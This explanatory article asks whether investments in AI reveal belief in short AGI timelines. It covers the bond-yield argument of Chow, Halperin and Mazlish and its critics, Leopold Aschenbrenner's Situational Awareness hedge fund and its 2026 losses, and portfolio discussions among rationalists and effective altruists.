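# Investing in AI as evidence of belief in short AGI timelines

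## The claim that markets do not expect transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Transformative AI is a related idea defined by its effects. It is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, through explosive growth or catastrophe. People with short timelines believe that AGI or transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years. Critics often reply that these people do not invest as if they believed it. Someone who expects explosive growth or human extinction within a decade ought to hold an unusual portfolio, and the economist Tyler Cowen, among others, has challenged AI pessimists on this point. The critics add that financial markets, in which well-informed people stand to lose money by being wrong, also show no sign of expecting transformative AI.

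The complaint about portfolios relies on revealed belief, which is what people's choices, rather than their words, suggest they believe when they have something to lose. Some believers in short timelines have invested based on that belief. The most visible is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded a hedge fund (a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people) based on his forecasts.

An investor is long an asset if they gain when its price rises, and short if they gain when it falls. The usual way to go short is to borrow the asset, sell it, and buy it back later, hoping the price will have fallen. Options are contracts that make a similar bet for an upfront fee. A call option pays off if the price rises above a set level, and a put option pays off if it falls below one. Leverage means investing borrowed money on top of one's own, which multiplies gains and losses. A bond is a loan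 that investors can trade, and its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it now and holds it to maturity. The yield falls when the bond's price rises, because the buyer has paid more for the same repayments. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Several governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and the yields on these bonds measure the real interest rate fairly directly.

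### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

The most careful case that markets do not expect transformative AI rests on those bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, published it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 January 2023, under the title *AGI and the EMH*. (Aschenbrenner is among the people they thank for conversations and comments.)

Their starting point is why anyone saves. Money put aside is worth having later only if the saver is still alive, and it matters most if the saver is not much richer by then. A person who expects to be fabulously wealthy next year has little reason to save this year, and neither does a person who expects to be dead. If enough people think either thing, the supply of savings shrinks, and borrowers have to offer more interest to get hold of what remains. Economists call the underlying motive consumption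 smoothing, and a short formula known as the Ramsey rule summarises it:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate over the same period. The term ρ (rho) is time discounting, or how much less people value the future than the present. It includes both impatience and the chance of dying before the future comes. The term σ (sigma) measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. The higher it is, the more eagerly someone who expects to become rich will try to spend some of that wealth early.

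If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. If everybody knows that growth will jump to 30% a year, a common benchmark for the "explosive growth" that AI might bring, the real rate becomes 31%. No real rate in the three authors' data exceeded 5%.

The risk of extinction raises real interest rates through time preference (ρ) rather than growth (g). The post gives an example with a 50% chance that humanity goes extinct next year, income otherwise unchanged, and a market interest rate of zero. Borrowing $10 then costs $5 in expectation, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when a surviving borrower would owe $20 and the expected repayment would be $10. Real rates would therefore be high whether investors expected extinction or rapid growth.

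Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as a gauge of market expectations because transformative AI could move share prices either way. Fear of extinction should push them down. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the argument from November 2023, explains that hope of rapid growth has no clear effect on share prices, because it promises larger profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them.

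To test the rule for growth, the post plots real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against growth over the following ten to twenty years, and the two rise together. The academic version adds survey forecasts of inflation from 89 countries, with similar results. A later forum post, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, objects that interest rates and growth were both higher a few decades ago and have both drifted down, so the many observations may reflect only one pair of trends. There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so the argument relies on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.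 These cases support the idea that people save less when they expect a shorter future, but they fall far short of showing what bond yields would do if a whole society came to expect its own end.

### What short timelines would do to the 30-year rate

The post treats the arrival of transformative AI as uncertain and gives it a probability for each year. The baseline comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the technology by comparing trends in computing power with the human brain. Her 2022 update put the median arrival date at 2040. The post assumes that when transformative AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies and an 85% chance that economic growth rises to 30% a year. Until then, the economy grows at 1.8% a year. The results below are from January 2023.

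| Assumed chance of transformative AI | 30-year real rate in the model of Chow and colleagues |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points higher |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points higher |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timelines) | about 3 points higher, at 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points higher |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points higher |

The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, up from below zero that March. Even with no AI in it, the model gives a higher rate of 2.8%. The paper attributes this gap to the model's simplicity and recommends looking at the differences between rows instead of the levels.

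The differences roughly reflect the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. A bond's repayment is worth very little to its owner once that has happened, because the owner is then either dead or rich, so lenders want extra interest about equal to that chance. A 50% chance within five years is nearly 13% a year, and the model's rate rises by 13 points. The odds of a good outcome hardly matter for the same reason. Under Cotra's timelines, raising the chance of extinction, given transformative AI, from zero to 100% lifts the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

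The table also shows that real interest rates are a blunt measure of expectations about AI. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add half a point, but American real rates had just risen by two points in a single year, which the authors attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A half-point effect would be undetectable among changes that large. If the rule holds, bond prices can still show whether markets believe transformative AI is both likely and close, and the post says that markets are "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years.

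Rates have risen since. In a podcast interview recorded on 31 March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. That is a little over a percentage point above its late 2022 level, about what the old model would predict for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin thinks monetary policy, rather than expectations of transformative AI, probably explains most of the rise from the pandemic lows, and that heavy borrowing by firms building data centres is probably already adding to it. He concedes that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates, but argues that 2.75% is still far too low for markets to be expecting growth of 10% or 30% within a few years.

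The paper has also changed. Its June 2026 version is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) says the paper's core argument is still that faster growth and a higher risk of extinction each raise real rates, but also reports some exceptions. If AI makes people less certain about their future consumption, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. An appendix lists further models in which yields could stay flat or fall while growth expectations rise, for instance because consumers are short-sighted or because the economy keeps inventing new things for rich people to want. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises the 2026 version as finding an ambiguous effect on the equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds.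 Andrews and Farboodi find that yields fall around major AI releases, and an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AGI lowers rates.

### Long timelines or a mispriced market

Chow and colleagues present two possibilities, depending on whether the efficient market hypothesis (the EMH of the title) holds for bonds. The hypothesis is that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. Prices can still be wrong, as long as nobody can tell in which direction. If the hypothesis holds, low real rates are evidence that transformative AI is probably decades off, and people with short timelines should lengthen them. If it fails, those people know something that bond prices don't reflect, and they can make a great deal of money from it.

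The post gives rough estimates of how much investors could gain by betting on higher interest rates. When rates rise by one percentage point, a bond loses a percentage of its value roughly equal to its duration, a measure in years of how far off its payments are. If rates rose by three points, a fund of long inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60%, and short sellers would profit. The same rise would reduce the value of all privately held US government debt, about $17 trillion with an average duration of four years, by about $2 trillion. For bonds with more than ten years to run, the post's estimate is $1 trillion. According to the post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he was short 30-year government bonds.

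They also suggest borrowing. Anyone who expects money to lose its importance soon should want it now, whether to spend on parties or, as they would prefer, on AI safety work. "If short timelines are your true belief in your heart of hearts", they write, you should think hard about how much you could earn.

Low rates could mean that investors do not expect transformative AI, or that investors are wrong, but they could also mean that r = ρ + σg is a poor guide to an event so far outside past experience. The post comes close to naming this third possibility but leaves it out of the choice it offers. Eugene Fama described the same difficulty in 1970, when he pointed out that nobody can test market efficiency alone, because judging whether a price is right takes a theory of what the right price would be. The exceptions in the 2026 version matter because the equation may not apply.

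The post supports market efficiency with anecdotes, including one about the economist Armen Alchian, who worked out from share prices that lithium was the secret ingredient in the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. Shares in lithium producers had soared, while shares in producers of radioactive metals had not moved. Some readers offered covid as a counterexample. One recalled that a forum post had made the case for worry on 26 January 2020, almost four weeks before American shares began to crash. Another answered that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. On either account, the market caught up within weeks because the evidence became impossible to ignore. The better objections to the bond argument deny that transformative AI would produce such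 evidence in time for anyone to profit.

### Why prices might not correct

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* makes the objection with a thought experiment. A machine takes in $1 and later pays out $100, plus fair compensation for the wait. A patient investor would pay $99 for it today. But suppose the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives, when money is nearly useless because its owner is dead or has everything. The machine would then be worthless to whoever holds it on the last day before transformative AI, so nobody would buy it from the previous owner, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier owner back to the present. The machine is therefore worth nothing now, even to an investor who is certain that transformative AI is coming.

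A short position in bonds is better than that, since it pays as soon as rates rise, which could be years earlier. The post accepts this but argues that rates would rise only after something like tens of millions of people had begun to save less. A rich investor who is convinced can spend more, but no individual spends enough to noticeably reduce the world's supply of savings. Shorting bonds is therefore a bet that ordinary savers will come to believe in short timelines, early enough for the investor to enjoy the winnings, and that they will respond by saving less. They might instead save more, for fear of losing their jobs.

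Others in the discussion made this point about extinction in particular. Markets forecast well when a trader who sees something early can count on everyone else seeing it later, because the price then moves and the trader profits. This might happen with an approaching asteroid, since astronomers could publish its course and everybody would agree on the date. It probably would not happen with extinction from AI. If people were still arguing about the danger the day before, a trader who had bet on extinction would never get to profit, so traders would have no reason to move prices to reflect the risk.

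Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say that refusing the bet on such grounds requires believing both that AI will overwhelm humanity almost overnight and that the forces pushing markets towards accuracy are too weak for prices to show anything beforehand. They have a point about the speed. If AI produced several years of very fast growth or visible disaster before anything final happened, investors would have time to notice and interest rates would have time to rise. The objection is therefore strong if the end is sudden but much weaker if it is gradual. They add that the objection does not apply to borrowing in order to spend, because the borrower has the money today whether or not the market ever corrects. That is true, but few lenders will give a large unsecured loan, due in fifteen years, to someone who plans to spend it at once.

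Another objection is that bond traders have never considered transformative AI. One commenter on the original post guessed that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all", and warned against treating prices as a mystical source of information when they only reflect what traders think. Another replied that many people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. A third pointed out that Jane Street does not make years-long bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Another reader thought this did not matter, because ignoring an important probability creates as large a profit opportunity for others as misjudging it. But such an opportunity corrects a price only if someone with enough capital and patience trades on it.

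Investors who expect transformative AI may have too little capital to move prices much. Under the reply about the money machine, a commenter addressed there as Carl reports knowing many investors who expect transformative AI soon and are betting on it. They buy AI stocks, which offer better returns than betting against bonds, and they like cheap 30-year mortgages. They also give weight to futures in which property still counts after AGI, so they would see some value in the money machine. But their capital is small compared with the sums that set share prices, let alone the far larger bond market. If their buying drove AI shares far above today's prices, a larger pool of investors who do not share their view would sell to them and limit the rise. In theory, markets become efficient as well-informed investors grow richer and come to dominate, but this can take longer than a short timeline allows.

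### Three questions that come apart

Three questions have become confused with one another in this dispute: whether believers in short timelines act on their forecasts, whether they think the market is wrong, and whether the market expects transformative AI.

People can act on a forecast without making a trade. Halperin says in the Mercatus Center interview that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and changing their own careers, because of their beliefs about AI. Someone who stops paying into a pension or leaves a good job to work on AI safety has also made a costly choice that would not appear on a brokerage statement.

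A person with short timelines may still think the market prices AI shares about right, and so own no more of them than anyone else. Someone with no opinion on AGI may buy shares in a chipmaker because next year's sales look good. Buying AI stock is therefore consistent with both short timelines and simple optimism about earnings. Telling them apart requires details of the bet, such as its size, its dates and what would make it fail.

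What the market expects depends on all the investors who set a price, weighted by their money, so a handful of rich believers in short AGI timelines reveal little about it. In Carl's view, believers do act on their forecast and think the market is wrong, even though most of the money in the market does not share that forecast. Chow and colleagues agree with Carl that most of the money does not share it, but they disagree with him about whether this should make a believer doubt the forecast.

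## Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote down his forecast before he traded on it, so readers can compare his trades with it. He was born in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 and helped found its effective altruism chapter. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2023 joined an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. He says the document he shared was harmless and that OpenAI actually fired him over a memo he had written about its poor security. OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason.

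Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay predicting AGI by 2027. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, describes the argument as an extrapolation. Language models had improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, and Aschenbrenner expected the trend to continue through AGI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He thought only a few hundred people understood this, and compared them to those who saw covid coming in early 2020 and bet against the stock market.

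According to a summary by the investment site Stock Alarm, Aschenbrenner also predicted in the essay that the largest cluster of AI chips would draw 1 gigawatt by 2026, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and 10 gigawatts by 2028. He expected a single cluster to cost a trillion dollars by 2030. As Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he was already an AI investor when he made the forecast, so he had a financial interest in it.

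He launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, the same year. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, puts their backing at roughly $225 million. Carl Shulman, who had long worked on forecasting AI, became director of research. When one investor asked Aschenbrenner why he had not started a venture capital fund, he replied that AGI would affect the economy so much that he could profit fully from it only in the world's most liquid markets. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, and by October it managed more than $1.5 billion.

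### How the forecast became a portfolio

To build on the scale that the essay described, AI companies would have to buy a great deal from suppliers that could not expand quickly, so Aschenbrenner looked for those suppliers. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), written for the Chinese company Tencent, describes in detail a later letter to investors in which he explained his reasoning about memory chips. He argued that AI agents that work for hours have to keep track of much more information than a chatbot answering one question, so memory limits how much work the processors can do. The fund bought shares in the Korean memory maker SK Hynix at about 180,000 won, and they later peaked at about 2.9 million won, sixteen times as much. It also bought shares in Kioxia and Sandisk, which make flash storage.

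Electricity was another bottleneck. The fund invested in the power producer Vistra and in Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells can supply a data centre that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. It also invested in Bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific, which already had sites with large power supplies that they could convert to house AI chips. Other investments included CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power.

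The essay was less accurate about politics than about construction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of its predictions, found that more than 250 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity were planned in the United States. But Aschenbrenner had warned against building AI clusters in the Gulf monarchies and expected the US government to take over the AI laboratories, and the government instead approved large chip exports to the Gulf. The fund's shares in power companies could rise whether or not he was right about politics.

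### How to read the March 2026 filing

Much of what outsiders know about the fund comes from Form 13F, which large investment managers in the United States file within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The form covers their US-listed shares and options but leaves out short sales, private companies and most foreign shares.

The fund's filing for March 2026 looked like a bet against AI. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counts $13.68 billion of reported positions, of which $8.46 billion, or 62%, were put options on nearly every major AI chip company. But a 13F reports an option at its notional value, which is the value of the shares it covers. If a fund pays $5 million for puts on $100 million of shares, the form lists $100 million, even though the fund can lose only $5 million. The $8.46 billion therefore reveals little about how much money Aschenbrenner had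 at risk in the puts, and the $13.68 billion total does not measure the size of the fund.

The puts may have been insurance that would pay out if AI stocks fell together and the memory and power shares lost money. Or Aschenbrenner may have thought that chip designers in particular were overpriced. It is impossible to tell which from the filing, because a 13F does not give an option's strike price or expiration date.

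The omissions were just as important. SK Hynix, one of his most successful investments, trades in Seoul. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and the fund's largest private holding, was not yet on any stock exchange. Goldman wrote in October 2025 that the fund invested in public companies rather than private start-ups, but according to 晓静 it had bought into Anthropic early that year. (Goldman also wrote that 13Fs leave out derivatives. In fact listed options do appear, and the $459 million of Intel calls in the same article came from a 13F.)

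### The crash of July 2026

The fund gained about 270% after fees in 2026 through May, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion*. By the end of June the gain was 439%, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

Reports of the fund's size differ partly because they refer to different dates. The fund had just over $4 billion early in the year, more than $20 billion when the Journal wrote about it around June, and nearly $40 billion at the end of June. NDTV's syndicated report *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* gives $45 billion for the start of July. A gain of 439% turns $4 billion into less than $22 billion, so much of the rest must have been new money from investors and the gains on it.

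In July investors began to doubt that the spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that memory stocks such as SK Hynix and Sandisk fell by about 30%, and that the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002. The fund's short positions did not protect it as they should have. Aschenbrenner had shorted Micron, an American memory maker, to offset the risk of owning SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. He had also shorted software and IT outsourcing companies, whose shares rose by 30% to 50%.

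The fund had borrowed from banks, with its shares as collateral. When the shares lost value, the banks made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet the calls, which pushed down the prices of those he still held. According to the Journal, which Roytburg cites, rival traders had worked out what he owned and were shorting it because they expected him to have to sell. He tried to raise cash by selling $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through.

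Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market prices. Some reports say Citadel bought all of it, but the Journal's *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) says Citadel bought only the part that the fund had financed with borrowed money. The fund repaid its lenders and kept its stake in Anthropic.

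Aschenbrenner told investors that day that the fund was down 67% for the month but still up about 80% for the year. Those returns are consistent with the earlier figure, since $100 invested in January had become $539 by the end of June, and a 67% loss would reduce that to $178. CTech, citing Reuters, applied the 67% only to a public portfolio of about $16 billion, but the arithmetic suggests that it describes the whole fund. A 67% loss would reduce a $45 billion fund to about $15 billion, whereas most reports say $10 billion remained, so at least one of these figures must be imprecise or use a different definition.

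The gain for the year also applies only to investors who had been in the fund since January. An investor who joined at the end of June lost two thirds of their money within weeks. Aschenbrenner was still asking investors for more money on the Friday before the crash.

### Borrowing and the size of the loss

Accounts of the borrowing also differ. Roytburg, citing the Journal, writes that the fund "was leveraged three to four times", and explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for each dollar of capital. But borrowing $3 against $1 of capital buys $4 of shares, while leverage of three usually means $3 of shares, bought with a $2 loan. 晓静 reports Aschenbrenner's own figures as about $1.60 of long positions and $1 of short positions for each dollar of capital, or $2.60 in all. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of capital. Part of the fund's money was in private companies,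 so its borrowing would be a larger multiple of the capital behind its public shares alone.

To illustrate leverage of about this size, suppose an investor with $1 borrows $2 and buys $3 of shares. If the shares fall by 22%, to $2.34, the investor still owes $2 and has 34 cents left. That is a loss of about two thirds, almost exactly the fund's loss in July. The shares are now worth about seven times the remaining capital, and a further fall of 15% would wipe it out, so the bank wants cash at once. Someone who had bought the same shares without borrowing would be down 22% and could wait.

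Aschenbrenner's figures give a similar result. A 30% fall in $1.60 of long positions loses 48 cents, and a net loss of 19% on $1 of short positions brings the total to 67 cents. The fund traded throughout the month and sold at a discount, so neither calculation reconstructs what happened, but in both, moderate changes in share prices are enough to cause the loss.

July was therefore a test of the fund's financing much more than of the forecast. Shares in the portfolio rose once news of the sale came out, and *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an awards article by Risk.net, reports that Citadel later unwound the positions at a profit. The discount would account for some of that profit, but the profit still suggests that forced selling had pushed prices too low. The stock picks were also partly to blame, since software stocks rose sharply when Aschenbrenner had bet that they would fall. Even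 so, a month of share prices is very weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

The borrowing is also hard to reconcile with the forecast. If the market was going to recognise AGI only in 2027 or later, the fund needed to hold its positions until then, even if prices fell first, and with bank loans it could not guarantee that. According to NDTV, Barclays had already turned the fund away because it was so exposed to a single sector.

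### Rebuilding the fund

Aschenbrenner stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Stanciuc reported that he made a new $400 million bet within about a week of the sale, and the fund's 13F showed $1.58 billion of positions as of 30 September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, along with smaller stakes in bitcoin miners and calls on Nebius, Sandisk and Bloom Energy. SharonAI fell by 58% in October, but the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned it then, because a 13F records holdings on only one day.

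The fund lost 65% in the third quarter and was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Since it had lost 67% in July, it gained about 6% over August and September.

Much of the fund's recovery has depended on Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The fund first invested when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and at the listing price its investment had risen 14.8-fold. After the listing, the portfolio was about 70% public shares and 30% private companies, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026).

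Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, summarising the Financial Times, says Aschenbrenner has talked to banks about borrowing again and may seek new outside money in 2027, though neither plan is final. Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*, reports that the fund is closed to new money for now and is hiring a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner's new motto is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

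That line comes from a letter he sent to investors on 24 November, which ran to more than 160 pages and soon leaked. His forecast has become more definite since 2024. He now expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", because AI is speeding up AI research. According to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), he projects that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. He admits that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data. He also concedes that researchers with AI help may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because computing power is scarce.

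In the letter, Aschenbrenner also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He estimates that professional investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion from Anthropic, which he equates to 0.3 to 0.6 years of normal AI progress, while his own central estimate for 2027 is three years' worth. He thinks Nvidia will lose its advantage because AI will be able to design chips and rewrite the software that ties customers to the company. He also expects superintelligence to raise real interest rates and hurt bonds, an effect that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for in bond prices and did not find.

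### What the fund reveals

Aschenbrenner has risked his own money on his forecast. A spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that he "has almost all of his net worth invested in the fund". He presumably lost about two thirds of that stake in the July crash. But the statement came from his own side before the crash and gave no amount. He was in his early twenties when the fund opened and had spent about a year at OpenAI, so his first stake was probably small compared with his backers' $225 million.

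Most of the money in the fund belonged to other people. Hedge funds commonly charge a yearly fee on assets and about a fifth of any profits. On those terms, a $10 billion profit would earn the manager $2 billion, while clients would bear any losses on their own money. A manager can therefore gain from a large, risky bet without being very confident in it. A reputation for bold predictions also helps him attract clients. These incentives make some former colleagues suspicious. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had either stopped worrying much about existential risk or was being disingenuous. Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the fund is meant to get financiers to take the forecast seriously.

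There is better evidence that he thinks the market underprices AGI. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x", and he repeated the claim with numbers in November 2026, after losing billions of dollars. He also told Patel that capital would "really matter" in the decade after AGI. Such a bet pays off only if investors survive to use the money, so it is weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

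The size of a bet can also be evidence of an investor's confidence. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly", referring to the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. In a simple version, the amount to invest per dollar of capital is the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the variance (the square of the volatility). If a portfolio's volatility is 50% a year, its variance is 0.25, so the formula justifies holding $3 of it per dollar of capital only if the investor expects it to return at least 75 percentage points a year more than the interest rate on the loan. An investor who borrowed that much would have to be extraordinarily confident or careless about risk, and it would be impossible to tell which from the trades alone.

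Most of the individual holdings are weaker evidence of a belief in short AGI timelines, since shares in memory makers and power companies also appeal to investors who simply expect good sales. The bets against software companies depend more on AI replacing skilled work, though an investor who simply doubted software profits might have made them too. Another investor who expected AGI by 2027 would still have had to judge which companies would do well, and could reasonably have owned Nvidia or preferred Micron to SK Hynix.

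The fund's investors and lenders had their own reasons for supplying money, so the $45 billion it reportedly managed at its peak does not measure how much was invested out of a belief in AGI by 2027. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who invested and became an adviser, was impressed by Aschenbrenner's inside knowledge and bold strategy, and acknowledged that he "could yet be proven wrong". The trading firm Jane Street also invested, and later disclosed a loss on the fund while refinancing its debt (Fortune, 2026). Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan lent against the portfolio, which required them only to expect repayment.

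## Public bets on AI stocks by rationalists and effective altruists

Rationalists try to reason more accurately, often by putting probabilities on their beliefs, and many meet on the forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that AI is among the greatest dangers facing humanity. People in both communities have publicly discussed how to invest for AGI. Most were investing their own savings, so unlike Aschenbrenner they had no client fees to earn. But private investors do not have to disclose their holdings, so what they say about their investments is hard to check.

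### The LessWrong dialogue of November 2023

In early November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked three people with experience in finance to help him design a portfolio that would do well if AGI arrived. The three were Will Eden, who invested in biotech start-ups; Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote about AI and had traded at Jane Street for two and a half years; and Noah Kreutter, who had about four years' experience in quantitative finance. The four published their conversation as *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (2023).

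Mowshowitz suggested planning for the futures in which money would be useful, which excludes extinction, revolution and perhaps utopia. That left a fairly gradual arrival of AGI, with rapid growth and high interest rates but working markets. An investor who accepts this reasoning can still think extinction quite likely, because the plan only covers futures in which it doesn't happen.

Eden and Kreutter disagreed about how specific the bet should be. Eden preferred a broad index fund, which automatically holds more of whichever companies succeed, and he thought the gains from AGI might be spread over thousands of firms. Kreutter proposed Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. He also liked call options with several years to run, because they offer leverage with a limited loss. He recommended shorting long-term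 government bonds as well, which Eden would not have done at the time. Mowshowitz warned that rates might fall for years before they rose, leaving the investor with "no capital to profit from being right later".

Habryka considered the index fund too cautious. He thought he disagreed with the market about how much AI would matter, and he wanted to invest 20% to 40% of his money on that view, even with an even chance of losing nearly all of the amount invested. His final plan put about half his portfolio in broad index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, 3% to 5% in each of Kreutter's six companies, and 2% to 5% in options. This was cautious for someone who disagreed so strongly with the market. He was also afraid of pressing the wrong button in a brokerage account and losing everything.

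Habryka's list was a plan, but two of the others disclosed positions they held. Kreutter owned individual shares, call options on stock indices and Microsoft, a short position in long-term bonds, and a lot of cash. Mowshowitz owned Microsoft, Google and Amazon and had a cheap fixed-rate mortgage. He said Nvidia looked cheap but did not say he owned any. Neither gave amounts. Habryka also quoted the investor Peter McCluskey, who had named eight semiconductor-related holdings, along with solar companies and builders of power grids. The quoted holdings did not include Nvidia.

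Kreutter thought most readers' largest asset was their future career, and he advised them to earn money early and avoid graduate school. For a 25-year-old with modest savings, following that advice would be a much bigger bet on short timelines than buying a few shares of Nvidia.

### How the advice turned out

About a year later, a commenter calculated that Kreutter's six stocks, weighted by company size, had returned 60% a year, far more than the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An AI and robotics fund that the participants had looked up during the conversation returned only 12% in 2024.

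Another commenter, who had worked at a hedge fund, replied that the six stocks should be compared with an equally risky, leveraged holding of the S&P 500 rather than with the index itself, because riskier shares should earn more in a good year. If the stocks were twice as volatile as the index, that holding would be $2 of the index for each $1 of capital. If the index returned 25% and the investor borrowed at 5%, the holding would have earned 45%, and the stocks' lead would have been 15 percentage points instead of 35.

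The Sharpe ratio makes a similar correction by dividing an investment's return above that of safe deposits by its volatility. The commenter put the six stocks at 2.0, the hedge fund's threshold for making a trade, and called that "pretty good". But a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so luck could account for much of that result. The six stocks also tend to rise and fall together, which makes them closer to one successful bet than to six.

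A commenter later rated the semiconductor picks as good advice, the large technology companies as okay and the bond short as less good. The bond short depended most directly on transformative AI, so the success of the other picks is weak evidence about whether the participants were right about AGI.

### Other bets on the record

An earlier thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, from around the end of 2022, recommended much the same companies. The investor who started it liked TSMC at 17 times yearly earnings and Samsung at under 9 times, and also listed Nvidia, then at 55 times earnings, Google, ASML and Intel. The investor asked readers who believed in the efficient market hypothesis not to post. One person replied that they were buying TSMC, ASML and the equipment maker Applied Materials in the ratio 2:2:1, but when asked, they could no longer remember the case for Applied Materials.

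Accounts of large profits on Nvidia are mostly second-hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, wrote in October 2024 that friends of his had made "a few million bucks" by buying Nvidia stock a few years before the boom. He did not buy any himself because he had little money or appetite for risk at the time and was not sure. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) recalls that people worried about AI safety told him to buy Nvidia, and that he profited from their advice. Neither writer gives a purchase date, a price or an amount.

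One commenter on the LessWrong dialogue listed a whole AI portfolio, with 15% in Microsoft, 10% in TSMC and no Nvidia, and reported that it was up enormously. The full list adds up to 100%, so it shows only how the commenter divided the AI money, not how much of their savings was in it.

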